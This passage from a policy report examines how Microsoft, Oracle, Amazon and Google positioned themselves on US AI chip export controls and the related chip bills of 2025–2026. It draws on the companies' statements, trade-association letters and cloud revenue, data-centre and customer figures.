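Smith wanted to keep the rest of the rule. He supported the requirement for certified, secure data centres and the strict duties on their operators, to stop chips from being diverted and keep adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough money to approve companies quickly and enforce the rule. These duties resemble the data centre licence he proposed in 2023, but they would depend on chip exports. His support for them shows that in 2025 he still favoured government approval for some data centres, at least abroad.

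Smith (2025) repeated the request in *Winning the AI Race*, his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, five days before BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. He told senators that Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries and that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips. He thought the fastest mover would probably win these markets, because countries that build on one AI platform tend to stay with it.

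### The objection to removing the limits

Smith's version would have addressed smuggling and perhaps misuse, but not the worry that AI infrastructure would move abroad, since companies could still build well-guarded data centres in places like Abu Dhabi. Smith said that the solid majority of Microsoft's computing power would remain in the United States, but his proposal would not have required this of Microsoft or any other company.

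Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser at RAND, defended the rule, telling Swanson that it would protect American and allied supply chains before they went to "the highest subsidy bidder". In a letter to the Trump administration about AI offshoring, Senators Warren and Rounds agreed with critics that the Diffusion Rule was too complicated. But they argued that export controls discourage companies from moving critical technology abroad, and cited the fall in America's share of world chip production from 37% in 1990 to 12%.

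Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further than either senator. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to preserve and strengthen the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted tighter limits on how many H100s Tier Two countries could import, the opposite of what Smith requested. The industry was therefore divided on the limits, though cloud and chip companies produced most of the public criticism.

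### Where Microsoft and Oracle agreed and differed

Both companies wanted to end the numerical limits for friendly countries and thought Tier Two was far too large. They also agreed that China should not get advanced American chips and that China would gain customers from the rule.

Glueck called BIS's fears of diversion unfounded and its security standards unworkable, but Smith considered those standards the most valuable part of the rule. Smith wanted to repair the rule, whereas Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw it and consult the industry before writing another.

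Tilden, the invented provider from the last section, owns 200,000 chips and wants 40,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times what the 7% limit allows. Smith's proposal would have let Tilden install all 40,000 if BIS approved the company and an outside assessor certified the site. Under Glueck's, Tilden might have avoided both requirements, unless a customer was training a frontier model or the site was large enough to attract attention.

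Smith's version would also have required a well-staffed BIS, because officials have to examine each company and check that it keeps its promises. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Trump administration had decided to cut the agency's budget by 10.5% that year. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS could enforce the rule as it stood.

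### What Amazon and Google said for themselves

Amazon made its clearest statement a few hours after Smith's post, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in a television interview that the company shared the concern about limits on "natural allies of the US", as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). He argued that those countries would need more chips and that the United States would lose the business and the relationships if it did not supply them.

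Jassy agreed with Microsoft and Oracle about limits on allies, but he did not mention security standards or say whether BIS should amend or withdraw the rule. His interview answer was also imprecise. "Natural allies" could mean Poland and Israel, or could include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Bloomberg named among the countries affected.

Amazon's response to the government's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan adds little. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, the company asked for access to cloud services and chips, but the chip request may or may not concern export rules. Most of the points in the summary concern electricity, training, international standards and the government's own use of AI.

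In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, Google warned that the Diffusion Rule might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and undermine the administration's economic goals. Google supported the rule's national security aims but thought its effects could be counterproductive. Fortune's summary, that Google didn't like the rule "at all", is stronger than the company's wording.

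Google did not identify the burdens in its filing. It may have meant the 7% limit, as Oracle did, or the security standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. Google promised a more detailed analysis by the 15 May deadline, but it is unclear whether it submitted one, since BIS announced the rescission two days earlier. Google also asked the government to fund BIS properly, give the agency AI tools to detect smuggling and speed up licensing. Microsoft too favoured a better-equipped regulator, while Glueck mainly complained about what BIS had done.

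Google also published a blog summary, which was even more general. In it, Google asked for export controls that protect national security and let American companies provide AI services abroad, which nearly everyone in the dispute could have supported.

The Semiconductor Industry Association was more outspoken than either company. It said it was "deeply disappointed" when the rule came out, and later argued in a comment that an overly complex system would make foreign AI products more attractive. But the association represents the chip industry, and it is unclear whether any of the four cloud companies spoke through it.

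### Statements since the rescission

It is not established how the four companies reacted when the rule was rescinded in May 2025, or how they view the worldwide licensing draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 and the remote access rule of November 2026.

Oracle got more of what it had asked for from the rescission than Microsoft did. BIS stopped enforcing the entire rule, including the security standards that Smith wanted to keep, although it did not start the public consultation that Glueck had proposed. The November 2026 rule is closer to Smith's request, because it sets conditions for American companies' data centres in places such as Malaysia without capping the number of chips. It targets data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, which partly resembles Glueck's idea of focusing on large users. None of this shows that either company influenced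 the rule.

Amazon welcomed the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, and emphasised energy and infrastructure for data centres. This is weak evidence of what Amazon wanted from export rules, because Anthropic praised the same plan, although it wanted to tighten limits on allies and Amazon had opposed them. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduced Anthropic's statement, which welcomed the plan while calling for "strong export controls".

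### Audience and timing

The companies wrote for the officials who could change the rule, and the Trump administration replaced those officials on 20 January 2025. In January, Microsoft's Brad Smith was commenting on a rule that the Biden administration had just announced. In his February post, he praised Vice President Vance's message at an AI summit in Paris, mentioned the trade deficit and repeatedly called the policy the "Biden" rule. GZERO Media's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far* noted that Microsoft had waited until then to criticise it. Smith's public statements don't show whether he changed his mind or had always disliked the limits and waited for an administration more likely to remove them.

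Microsoft's support for the security standards is more certain, because Smith said under Biden that he was confident the company could meet them and asked Trump to keep them. Oracle's basic position also stayed the same after the inauguration. Jassy said he did not know how the new administration felt about the rule, so he was probably less concerned with matching its views.

A signed statement publicly commits a company to a position, and others can quote it if the company later says something different. It doesn't show what the company asked for in private or which demand it would have given up to secure another. For example, Smith wanted to end the limits and keep the standards, but he did not say whether he would prefer the rule as written to no rule at all.

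| Company | Date | What it opposed | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 19 December 2024 | Country quotas, the list of 20 favoured countries and controls on model weights | Government action against malicious users of AI |
| Oracle | 5 January 2025 | The worldwide licence requirement, FedRAMP High abroad and the lack of consultation | Controls on weapons uses and frontier model development, and scrutiny of very large sites |
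| Microsoft | 13 January 2025 | Nothing in the quoted statement | The security standards, which it said it could meet |
| Oracle | 4 February 2025 | The whole rule, especially the percentage limits and security standards | The ban on chips for Tier Three, and a new rule after public consultation |
| Microsoft | 27 February 2025 | Tier Two status for allies, and limits on chip numbers | Security standards, restrictions on adversaries' use of AI services, and more resources for enforcement |
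| Amazon | 27 February 2025 | Limits on "natural allies" | Nothing specific |
| Google | 13 March 2025 | "Disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers | The rule's national security aims, and a better-funded BIS |
| Microsoft | 8 May 2025 | Limits on chip numbers | Security standards for data centres abroad |

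## Reported lobbying and trade-association letters on the chip bills of 2025 and 2026

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Congress began considering who should get advanced chips. The four cloud companies have since issued few signed statements. The best evidence of their views on the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, is a newspaper report. For the Chip Security Act and two other bills that lawmakers added to the defence bill in 2026, the best evidence is a statement from a trade association with about 80 members.

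### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before they sold advanced AI chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia already needed an export licence for such sales, and the bill would have added a condition. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) summed it up as "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm". "Capacity harm" presumably means using factory time or memory to build a weaker chip for China when it could have gone to American orders.

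Suppose a chipmaker can produce 500,000 chips in a quarter. American customers have ordered 480,000, and a Chinese company has offered a higher price for 50,000. Without the bill, the chipmaker could fill the Chinese order if it had a licence, leaving its American customers 30,000 chips short until the next quarter. Under the bill, it could send only 20,000 to China. If Tilden, the smaller of the two invented cloud providers, had ordered all 30,000 missing chips and could rent them out at $2 an hour each, the delay would cost it about $130 million in revenue.

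The bill also had a "trusted entities" clause, which would have let qualifying American companies install chips in their own data centres abroad without export licences. In late 2025, this would have been most useful in places such as Saudi Arabia, where exporters had needed a licence for advanced chips even before the Diffusion Rule. If Tilden had qualified, it could have sent 40,000 chips to its own site in Riyadh without applying to BIS for a licence, while a Saudi competitor would still have needed one.

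The clause was close to what Brad Smith of Microsoft had requested in February 2025, and BIS gave American companies a similar exemption in November 2026. By then the GAIN AI Act had failed.

### What Microsoft and Amazon reportedly wanted

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and that AWS officials had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Google had not taken a position. Oracle's view is not established.

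The claim about AWS is weaker evidence than the one about Microsoft. Senate staff who wanted the bill to pass had a reason to make its backing look broad, and a friendly remark in a meeting can end up reported as "support". Amazon could also have described its view differently to different offices.

On the other hand, AWS had good reasons to keep quiet even if it strongly favoured the bill. It buys many chips from Nvidia, which opposed the bill and decides which customers get its newest products first. The White House sided with Nvidia, according to Faisal. A cloud company that publicly supported the bill risked annoying both its main chip supplier and the president. Microsoft took that risk, so its support means more than, for example, Amazon's welcome for the president's own AI Action Plan.

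It is unclear which part of the bill appealed to Microsoft and Amazon. They may have wanted earlier access to chips, the exemption for their foreign sites, or fewer chips for their Chinese competitors. The bill was also compatible with what both had said about the Diffusion Rule, because it gave American buyers priority over buyers in China but not over those in Poland or Israel. A company could object to limits on friendly countries and still accept limits on China, so support for the bill is poor evidence that Microsoft or Amazon had come to favor export controls in general.

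Google's silence is hard to interpret. Google designs many of its own AI chips and so depends less on Nvidia, but Amazon also designs chips and reportedly supported the bill.

Oracle's silence is slightly more surprising, because Ken Glueck's posts on the Diffusion Rule show that the company did not habitually avoid such disputes. It may have liked the bill, disliked it, or decided that a public argument with Nvidia wasn't worth it.

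### Were American buyers waiting?

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. If so, the bill would have solved a problem that did not exist. But supporters argued that it would address domestic shortages and help American companies innovate, according to Bloomberg Government.

Nvidia's argument is awkward for Nvidia as well as for the bill's supporters. If no American customer was waiting for chips, Nvidia could easily have shown this and met the new condition with little more than paperwork. The bill could hurt Nvidia badly only if American customers were waiting, in which case the bill's main premise was correct, or if the government made it very hard to prove that none were.

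That second possibility was real, because a "backlog" is hard to define for a product that customers order a year ahead, when most of them are waiting for deliveries. A large cloud provider might order more than it needed to protect its place in the queue, which would lengthen the backlog and keep chips from China even if no American company could have used them yet. BIS would have had to inspect order books and judge which orders were genuine.

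The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, made a related objection in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 8 September 2025, calling the bill "overly broad" (ITI, 2025). ITI said the bill would complicate export licensing, strain BIS's limited resources and put burdens on American chip companies that their Chinese competitors would not face. It wanted Congress to first make sure BIS could enforce its existing controls, and supported a proposed $122 million increase in the agency's budget.

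The point about resources was fair. The administration had proposed the increase but Congress had not yet funded it, and new duties without new staff would have slowed every licence, including those for countries nobody was worried about. This was a reason to add money to the bill, but it did not show that putting American buyers first was a bad idea.

### How the GAIN AI Act failed

In September 2025, the GAIN AI Act was in the manager's package (a bundle of amendments that senators expect to adopt together) for the Senate's defence bill, but it was dropped during negotiations. The Senate passed the final bill 77 to 20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

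Faisal attributes the removal to lobbying by Nvidia. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the bill, confronted Jensen Huang about the lobbying at the hearing of 3 December 2026, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The $5 million figure comes from an angry opponent and could not be confirmed from Nvidia's lobbying disclosures.

The bill failed despite support from Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers. They may not have lobbied hard for it. Nvidia stood to lose sales in a large market, while a cloud provider stood to gain somewhat faster deliveries and fewer licence applications, so Nvidia had more reason to spend money on lobbying. A newspaper report that a company told Senate staff it supported a bill does not show how much its lobbyists then worked for it, if at all.

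### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical check such as a periodic audit, as long as it reliably indicated whether the chip had been illegally diverted. A cloud company that ships its chips to its own data centre abroad is the exporter, so much of the duty would probably fall on it. Nvidia would have to build any feature that belongs inside the chip, but the cloud company would have to keep that feature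 running or let the auditors in. The details would depend on Commerce's rules.

One option is for a trusted server to send a signal to the chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after three milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most 300 km away and could well be in a data centre in southern Malaysia. A reply from southern China, at least 1,900 km from Singapore, would take 19 milliseconds or more. A fast reply therefore rules out China, but a slow one may just mean the network is busy, not that anyone has moved the chip. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to answer for it.

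This should be easier for a large cloud provider than for most buyers. Glueck said in 2025 that providers' chips were "on rails" and could hardly go missing. A company that keeps a good inventory also already has most of what an auditor would want to see.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. If auditors come at predictable times, a dishonest company can move chips before they arrive. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections and wants random or very short-notice visits. The risk is greatest with a small buyer that has a few hundred chips in a rented room, because a building of 40,000 chips is hard to empty and then refill a week later.

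Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which were shorter in the May 2025 version. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need a mechanism until December 2027. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, chiefly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, caused the delay. That is plausible but unproven, and it does not concern cloud companies.

Even a perfect mechanism would leave the rental gap open, because a chip that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would pass every check.

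### ITI's case against tracking

ITI opposed the Chip Security Act in its September 2025 letter and again in June 2026, when one of its senior vice presidents appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Both times, its main concern was what foreign customers would think. The 2025 letter predicted that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and that some allies would then prefer a slower Chinese chip they considered more private. ITI wanted Congress to support a study of location checks, as the president's AI Action Plan had proposed, before requiring any.

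Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, accepted that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify where a chip is, but he thought a government mandate would create the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI products. He pointed out that fears of an American "kill switch" had already led the European Union to consider whether it relied too much on foreign cloud services. He called allies' worries about American technology unfounded, but believed American companies could still lose business because of them.

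A location check can work without being able to turn the chip off or read its data, so a well-informed customer would have little to fear. But customers are not always well informed, and their governments may not trust an American agency's account of what the firmware does. The worry is probably more serious for cloud companies than for Nvidia, because the European concern Flynn described was about cloud services. Neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have made this argument in its own name.

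Nvidia, one of ITI's most important members, seems to have been less discouraging in private than ITI was in public. In November 2026, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because ITI argued chiefly that tracking would put customers off, which could be true even if the tracking worked. But a senator who had heard only from ITI might have thought the technology was less ready than Nvidia believed.

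Faisal reports that Nvidia then announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement weakens ITI's argument, since many foreign buyers of Nvidia's chips will have to accept tracking whether or not the bill passes. The four cloud companies are not neoclouds, so the bill could subject their foreign data centres to a kind of check that some smaller competitors will already face.

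### Two more bills for the package

In July 2026, the manager's package for the Senate's next defence bill included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reports that all three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial bipartisan support and that the White House had given technical help.

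The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which BIS allows into China case by case. Congress would also get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

The part on remote access probably matters more to a cloud company, which might not mind a ban on selling chips to its Chinese competitors but might object strongly to losing its own Chinese customers. Faisal reports that the bill also targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. He had co-sponsored a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and ITI thought that version was an improvement but still too vague.

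The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and press allies to adopt matching controls within 150 days. It is aimed at companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

ITI's opposition to the MATCH Act in September is a little surprising, because the bill has much the same aim that Flynn described in June. He complained then that allied companies were selling machines to China that American companies could not, and that China was using them to make AI chips. He wanted the United States to agree on common controls with its allies. But Flynn had also warned against unilateral measures and wanted Congress to consult allies, so ITI may have disliked the deadline and the pressure more than the controls.

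He also objected more broadly to bills of this type, arguing that Congress created BIS to keep export controls up to date and should not fix technical limits in law for years ahead. When ITI wrote to Congress in September 2026, it called 18 months "an eternity". Chips do improve quickly. BIS treated 12 months as about one generation when it set the Diffusion Rule's limits, so a Blackwell chip might be well behind the best chips by the end of the ban.

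Supporters wanted the rules to be harder to change because, Curi reports, they thought existing controls would not last. The short life of the Diffusion Rule supports their view. A company planning a data centre that will take three years to build might prefer a strict but lasting law to a mild rule that could be withdrawn, and Flynn himself told senators that businesses needed certainty. But a law passed in a hurry can contain mistakes in its details, which Congress is slow to correct.

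ITI's preferred solution was again a better-funded BIS. Congress had given the agency an extra $44 million, and ITI supported a further $215 million for 2027, which Flynn described as a 90% increase. That implies a budget of about $239 million before the increase, less than the price of 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Google and Microsoft, both ITI members, had also asked for a better-equipped BIS in early 2025.

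Outside the industry, the bills had an unusual mix of supporters. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three. So did three groups on the right, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, which wrote to the Republican leaders of the House in August (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Beijing had already denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

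Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace on 3 December that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wanted more military spending and money for the war with Iran (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The scandal, over Huang and a suspected Chinese agent, was still in the news. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing and expected concessions. Without the final text, it was unclear what cloud companies would have to do.

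### Anthropic leaves the association

ITI wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees on 3 September 2026, asking them to remove all three bills from the defence bill. Anthropic supported all three, and within days Curi reported that it was leaving ITI because of the letter.

An ITI spokesperson said that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of the members and that "our membership is aligned". The claim of alignment was easier to defend once Anthropic had left. A broad consensus need not be unanimous, and ITI did not say how it had reached its position, how many companies had spoken or whether any other members had disagreed.

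Flynn's testimony in June, for example, did not reflect the view of every ITI member. He praised members for using their AI models to find security flaws, citing Anthropic's programme as an example, and also criticised the Chip Security Act. Three months later, Anthropic left ITI, partly to show its support for that bill.

Anthropic's departure is stronger evidence of its position than a statement alone would be, because it lost its say in an association that lobbies on many subjects it presumably cares about, such as electricity for data centres. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to support the bills, which would make it harder for the Chinese AI developers it competes with to get the best chips.

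### What ITI's letters say about the four

Google and Microsoft both belonged to ITI in 2026. Flynn names them as members in his testimony, and Curi lists Google again in September. Amazon's and Oracle's membership is not established, so ITI's opposition is even weaker evidence of their positions.

ITI's opposition to the three bills does not establish that Google and Microsoft opposed them. ITI had also opposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, two months before the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported it. If Microsoft was already a member, it either disagreed with ITI or changed its mind that autumn. ITI had allowed for such differences in a footnote, which said the letter expressed members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company".

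Chip companies had the most to lose from the GAIN AI Act, and ITI represents several of them. A large cloud provider that liked the bill would have had to argue with its own suppliers within ITI, so it might well have let the letter go out and spoken to senators separately. The Wall Street Journal's account of AWS would fit this explanation if AWS belonged to ITI, but the explanation is a guess.

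Google and Microsoft also had plenty of reasons to stay in ITI even if they disagreed with it about chips. Flynn asked the Senate for faster permits for energy projects, investment in the electricity grid, lower trade barriers and money for computer science education. A cloud company that wants all of these would lose a lot by leaving over one letter. Staying is therefore much weaker evidence that a company agrees with ITI than leaving is that it disagrees.

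| Bill | What it could mean for an American cloud company | Known position of the four |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Earlier chip deliveries, and no export licences for its own foreign sites if it qualified | Microsoft in favour, AWS reportedly in favour, Google without a position, Oracle not established |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks or audits at its foreign data centres | No statement known |
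| AI Overwatch Act | Fewer chips for Chinese competitors, and possibly fewer Chinese customers | No statement known |
| MATCH Act | Indirect effects on the supply of chips | No statement known |

The companies' silence on the three later bills could mean several things. ITI may have been saying what Google and Microsoft wanted, in which case they had no need to repeat it and could avoid headlines about helping China. The companies may have disagreed with each other's reasons but accepted a joint letter. They may also have cared about only a few lines, such as the definition of remote access, and privately asked to change those while taking no view on the rest.

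Timing may also have given companies a reason to say nothing, even if they had strong opinions. In the autumn of 2026, publicly opposing the bills would have made a company appear to side with Nvidia during a spy scandal, and supporting them would have annoyed Nvidia, a supplier it still needed.

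## The companies' business in China, overseas data centres, chips and government contracts

Even when a company has said nothing about a bill, its customers, data centres and contracts give a rough idea of what the bill would cost it. If a provider rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each, a ban on such rentals would cut its revenue by about $175 million a year, though it might lose nothing if another customer is waiting for the chips. These figures can't show why an executive spoke or kept quiet. The provider may oppose the ban because of the money, because it thinks the ban would fail, or for both reasons.

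### Size of the cloud business

Amazon has the largest cloud business of the four. AWS took in $46 billion between July and September 2026, 39.3% more than a year earlier, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Microsoft's Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the same quarter, the first quarterly figure Microsoft had published for Azure, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Google Cloud more than doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

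Oracle's cloud infrastructure business is much smaller, with revenue of $7.4 billion for June to August, up 121% (Oracle, 2026). The four figures are not exactly comparable, because Google Cloud's includes office software such as business email, while Oracle's covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Microsoft also publishes a larger figure, $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", but that includes office software too.

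Oracle was adding nearly half as many AI chips as Amazon, with about a sixth of the cloud revenue. It said on 10 September that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers since the end of May, or about 2,900 a day. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 6,200 a day. The comparison is rough, since the chips differ in power and neither company gave a breakdown.

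Analysts' estimates from when the AI Diffusion Rule came out are therefore out of date. In early 2025, Oracle seemed to have far too few chips elsewhere for its plans in Malaysia to fit within the rule's 7% limit. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it would have needed about 930,000 chips worldwide. At its pace in the summer of 2026, Oracle could deliver that many in under a year.

However, they might not all have counted, because the limit applied to chips that a company owned. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* says that under the vast majority of Oracle's new contracts that quarter, customers either paid in advance or brought their own hardware. Customers that brought their own hardware presumably still owned it.

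Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, including robots and satellites. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend $200 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in a single quarter. Oracle invested $5 billion more in its latest quarter than the cash its operations generated, and it raised $20 billion by selling stock. Amazon and Alphabet were also spending more than they took in.

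All four companies have budgets large enough to bear the fixed costs of a rule easily. The hypothetical $20 million licence discussed earlier would cost less than 0.1% of Oracle's infrastructure revenue at its current rate. A rule that delayed a large site or blocked a large customer would cost far more.

### Two large customers

A few AI developers account for much of the money the four companies expect to receive. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power at their full value, including some whose stated value is only a maximum. Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion of these contracts. All of Oracle's comes from OpenAI's Stargate programme of very large data centres, and most of Microsoft's comes from a $250 billion commitment OpenAI made in October 2025. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and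 Anthropic together.

The largest known customer commitment to Google is from Anthropic. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the computing power. Anthropic can end the contracts if the provider commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

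| Company | Backlog (signed business not yet delivered) | How much comes from the large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion in September 2026 | 45% from OpenAI when the backlog was $625 billion |
| Oracle | $664 billion, reported in September 2026 | About 45%, if none of OpenAI's $300 billion has been used up |
| Amazon | $578 billion in September 2026 | About half from OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026 |
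| Google | Not established | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic |

The figures for Microsoft come from its *FY27 Q1* and its finance chief, Amy Hood. Fierce Network's *OpenAI in focus as Microsoft's $625B backlog faces scrutiny* cites Hood for the 45%. The figure for Amazon's backlog comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. The technology news site The Information, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, estimates that two customers make up half of that backlog.

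A backlog is a promise of future revenue, so it exaggerates how much a provider depends on a customer today. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, about 11% of its total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft could survive losing that, but Oracle's backlog is nearly ten times its revenue for the year to May 2026. Investors therefore watch OpenAI closely. Oracle's shares fell 6% on 8 October, the day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below a figure of about $70 billion that had circulated earlier.

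*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which describes the episode, also points out a limit of company filings. The numerical tests for what a company must disclose about a customer apply to a single year or a single transaction. Even an enormous ten-year contract can therefore appear only in part, and a smaller customer, such as a Chinese company renting a few thousand chips, may not appear at all.

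OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for foreign customers and controls on Chinese companies' remote access would not apply to them directly. But the operating licences that Microsoft proposed in 2023 would affect them a great deal, because both train highly capable models.

Delays in getting chips would also hold up payments from Anthropic, which Sean notes begin only as a provider hands over the computing power. AlphaSense reports that customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPU capacity, so Oracle has almost no spare capacity to offer if a shipment is late.

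These customers do not always agree with their providers about export rules. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before the two took opposite sides on the Diffusion Rule's limits in early 2025.

### Nvidia's chips and the companies' own

Google has designed AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for more than a decade. It uses them for its own models and rents them to customers. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to use up to a million of them. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. Microsoft started later, announcing its first AI chip, Maia, in November 2023 and a more powerful version in January 2026. It appears to rely on Nvidia much more than Google does.

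Oracle has no AI chip of its own. In late 2025, it sold its stake in Ampere, which designs general-purpose server processors. It buys chips from more than one supplier. In October 2025, it announced that it would install 50,000 chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, starting in the second half of 2026. That is a sixth of the number of GPUs Oracle delivered in the summer of 2026.

A cloud company that designs its own chips can keep installing some if Nvidia delivers late, although shortages of memory or of factory capacity in Taiwan could still delay it. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. If American orders were waiting, this priority would have been worth more per chip to Oracle than to Google, which designs its own chips.

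Export controls apply to any chip that meets the technical definition, including one a company designs itself. Google would need a licence to send a powerful enough TPU to a restricted destination, just as Nvidia would for one of its chips.

Amazon may soon have another reason to care about these rules. Jassy said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027. Until now, Amazon has mostly used its chips in its own data centres, where it can keep track of them. Once it sells them to other companies, it will, like Nvidia, not know for certain where they end up. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its requirement for a way to detect diverted chips could take effect at almost the same time as those sales.

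### Malaysia and the Gulf

All four companies promised large investments in Malaysia in 2024. Microsoft announced $2.2 billion over four years and Google $2 billion, both in May. Amazon opened a group of data centres there (a cloud "region") in August and said it would spend $6.2 billion by 2038. Oracle announced more than $6.5 billion in October.

Oracle's promise is by far the largest relative to the company's size. It equals about 22% of Oracle's annual cloud infrastructure revenue at the latest rate, compared with about 3% for Amazon and less than 2% for Microsoft and Google. The gap would have been wider in 2024, when Oracle's cloud business was much smaller.

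These announcements don't reliably show how many chips the companies will install. Amazon's total covers 14 years and probably includes running costs, and any of the companies may fill a building with ordinary servers. A company can also rent space in someone else's data centre without including the building in its headline figure. SemiAnalysis, which tracked individual sites, thought in early 2025 that Microsoft's plans would bring it very close to the 7% limit in Malaysia, which the company's promise of $2.2 billion would not suggest.

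Microsoft has the largest announced programme in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In November 2025, Brad Smith put the company's total investment there from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion. This includes $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, an Emirati AI company that had worried American officials because of its links to China.

Oracle's main project in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi that it announced in May 2025 with OpenAI, G42, Nvidia and others. G42 is building the site, and Oracle and OpenAI are to operate it. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for Malaysia, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s. The first stage was to be 200 megawatts, enough for about 140,000.

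Amazon has had a cloud region in the UAE since 2022, but its largest recent plans are in Saudi Arabia. In March 2024, it promised $5.3 billion for a Saudi cloud region. In May 2025, it announced a further project worth more than $5 billion with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. In November 2025, the two companies said they might install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

Google opened a cloud region in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, in 2023. In May 2025, Google and the country's sovereign wealth fund described a $10 billion partnership to build an AI centre. Microsoft and Oracle also have plans in the country, and in 2023 Oracle promised $1.5 billion as part of its plans.

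The Diffusion Rule placed Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia in Tier Two, so its country limits would have affected all of these projects.

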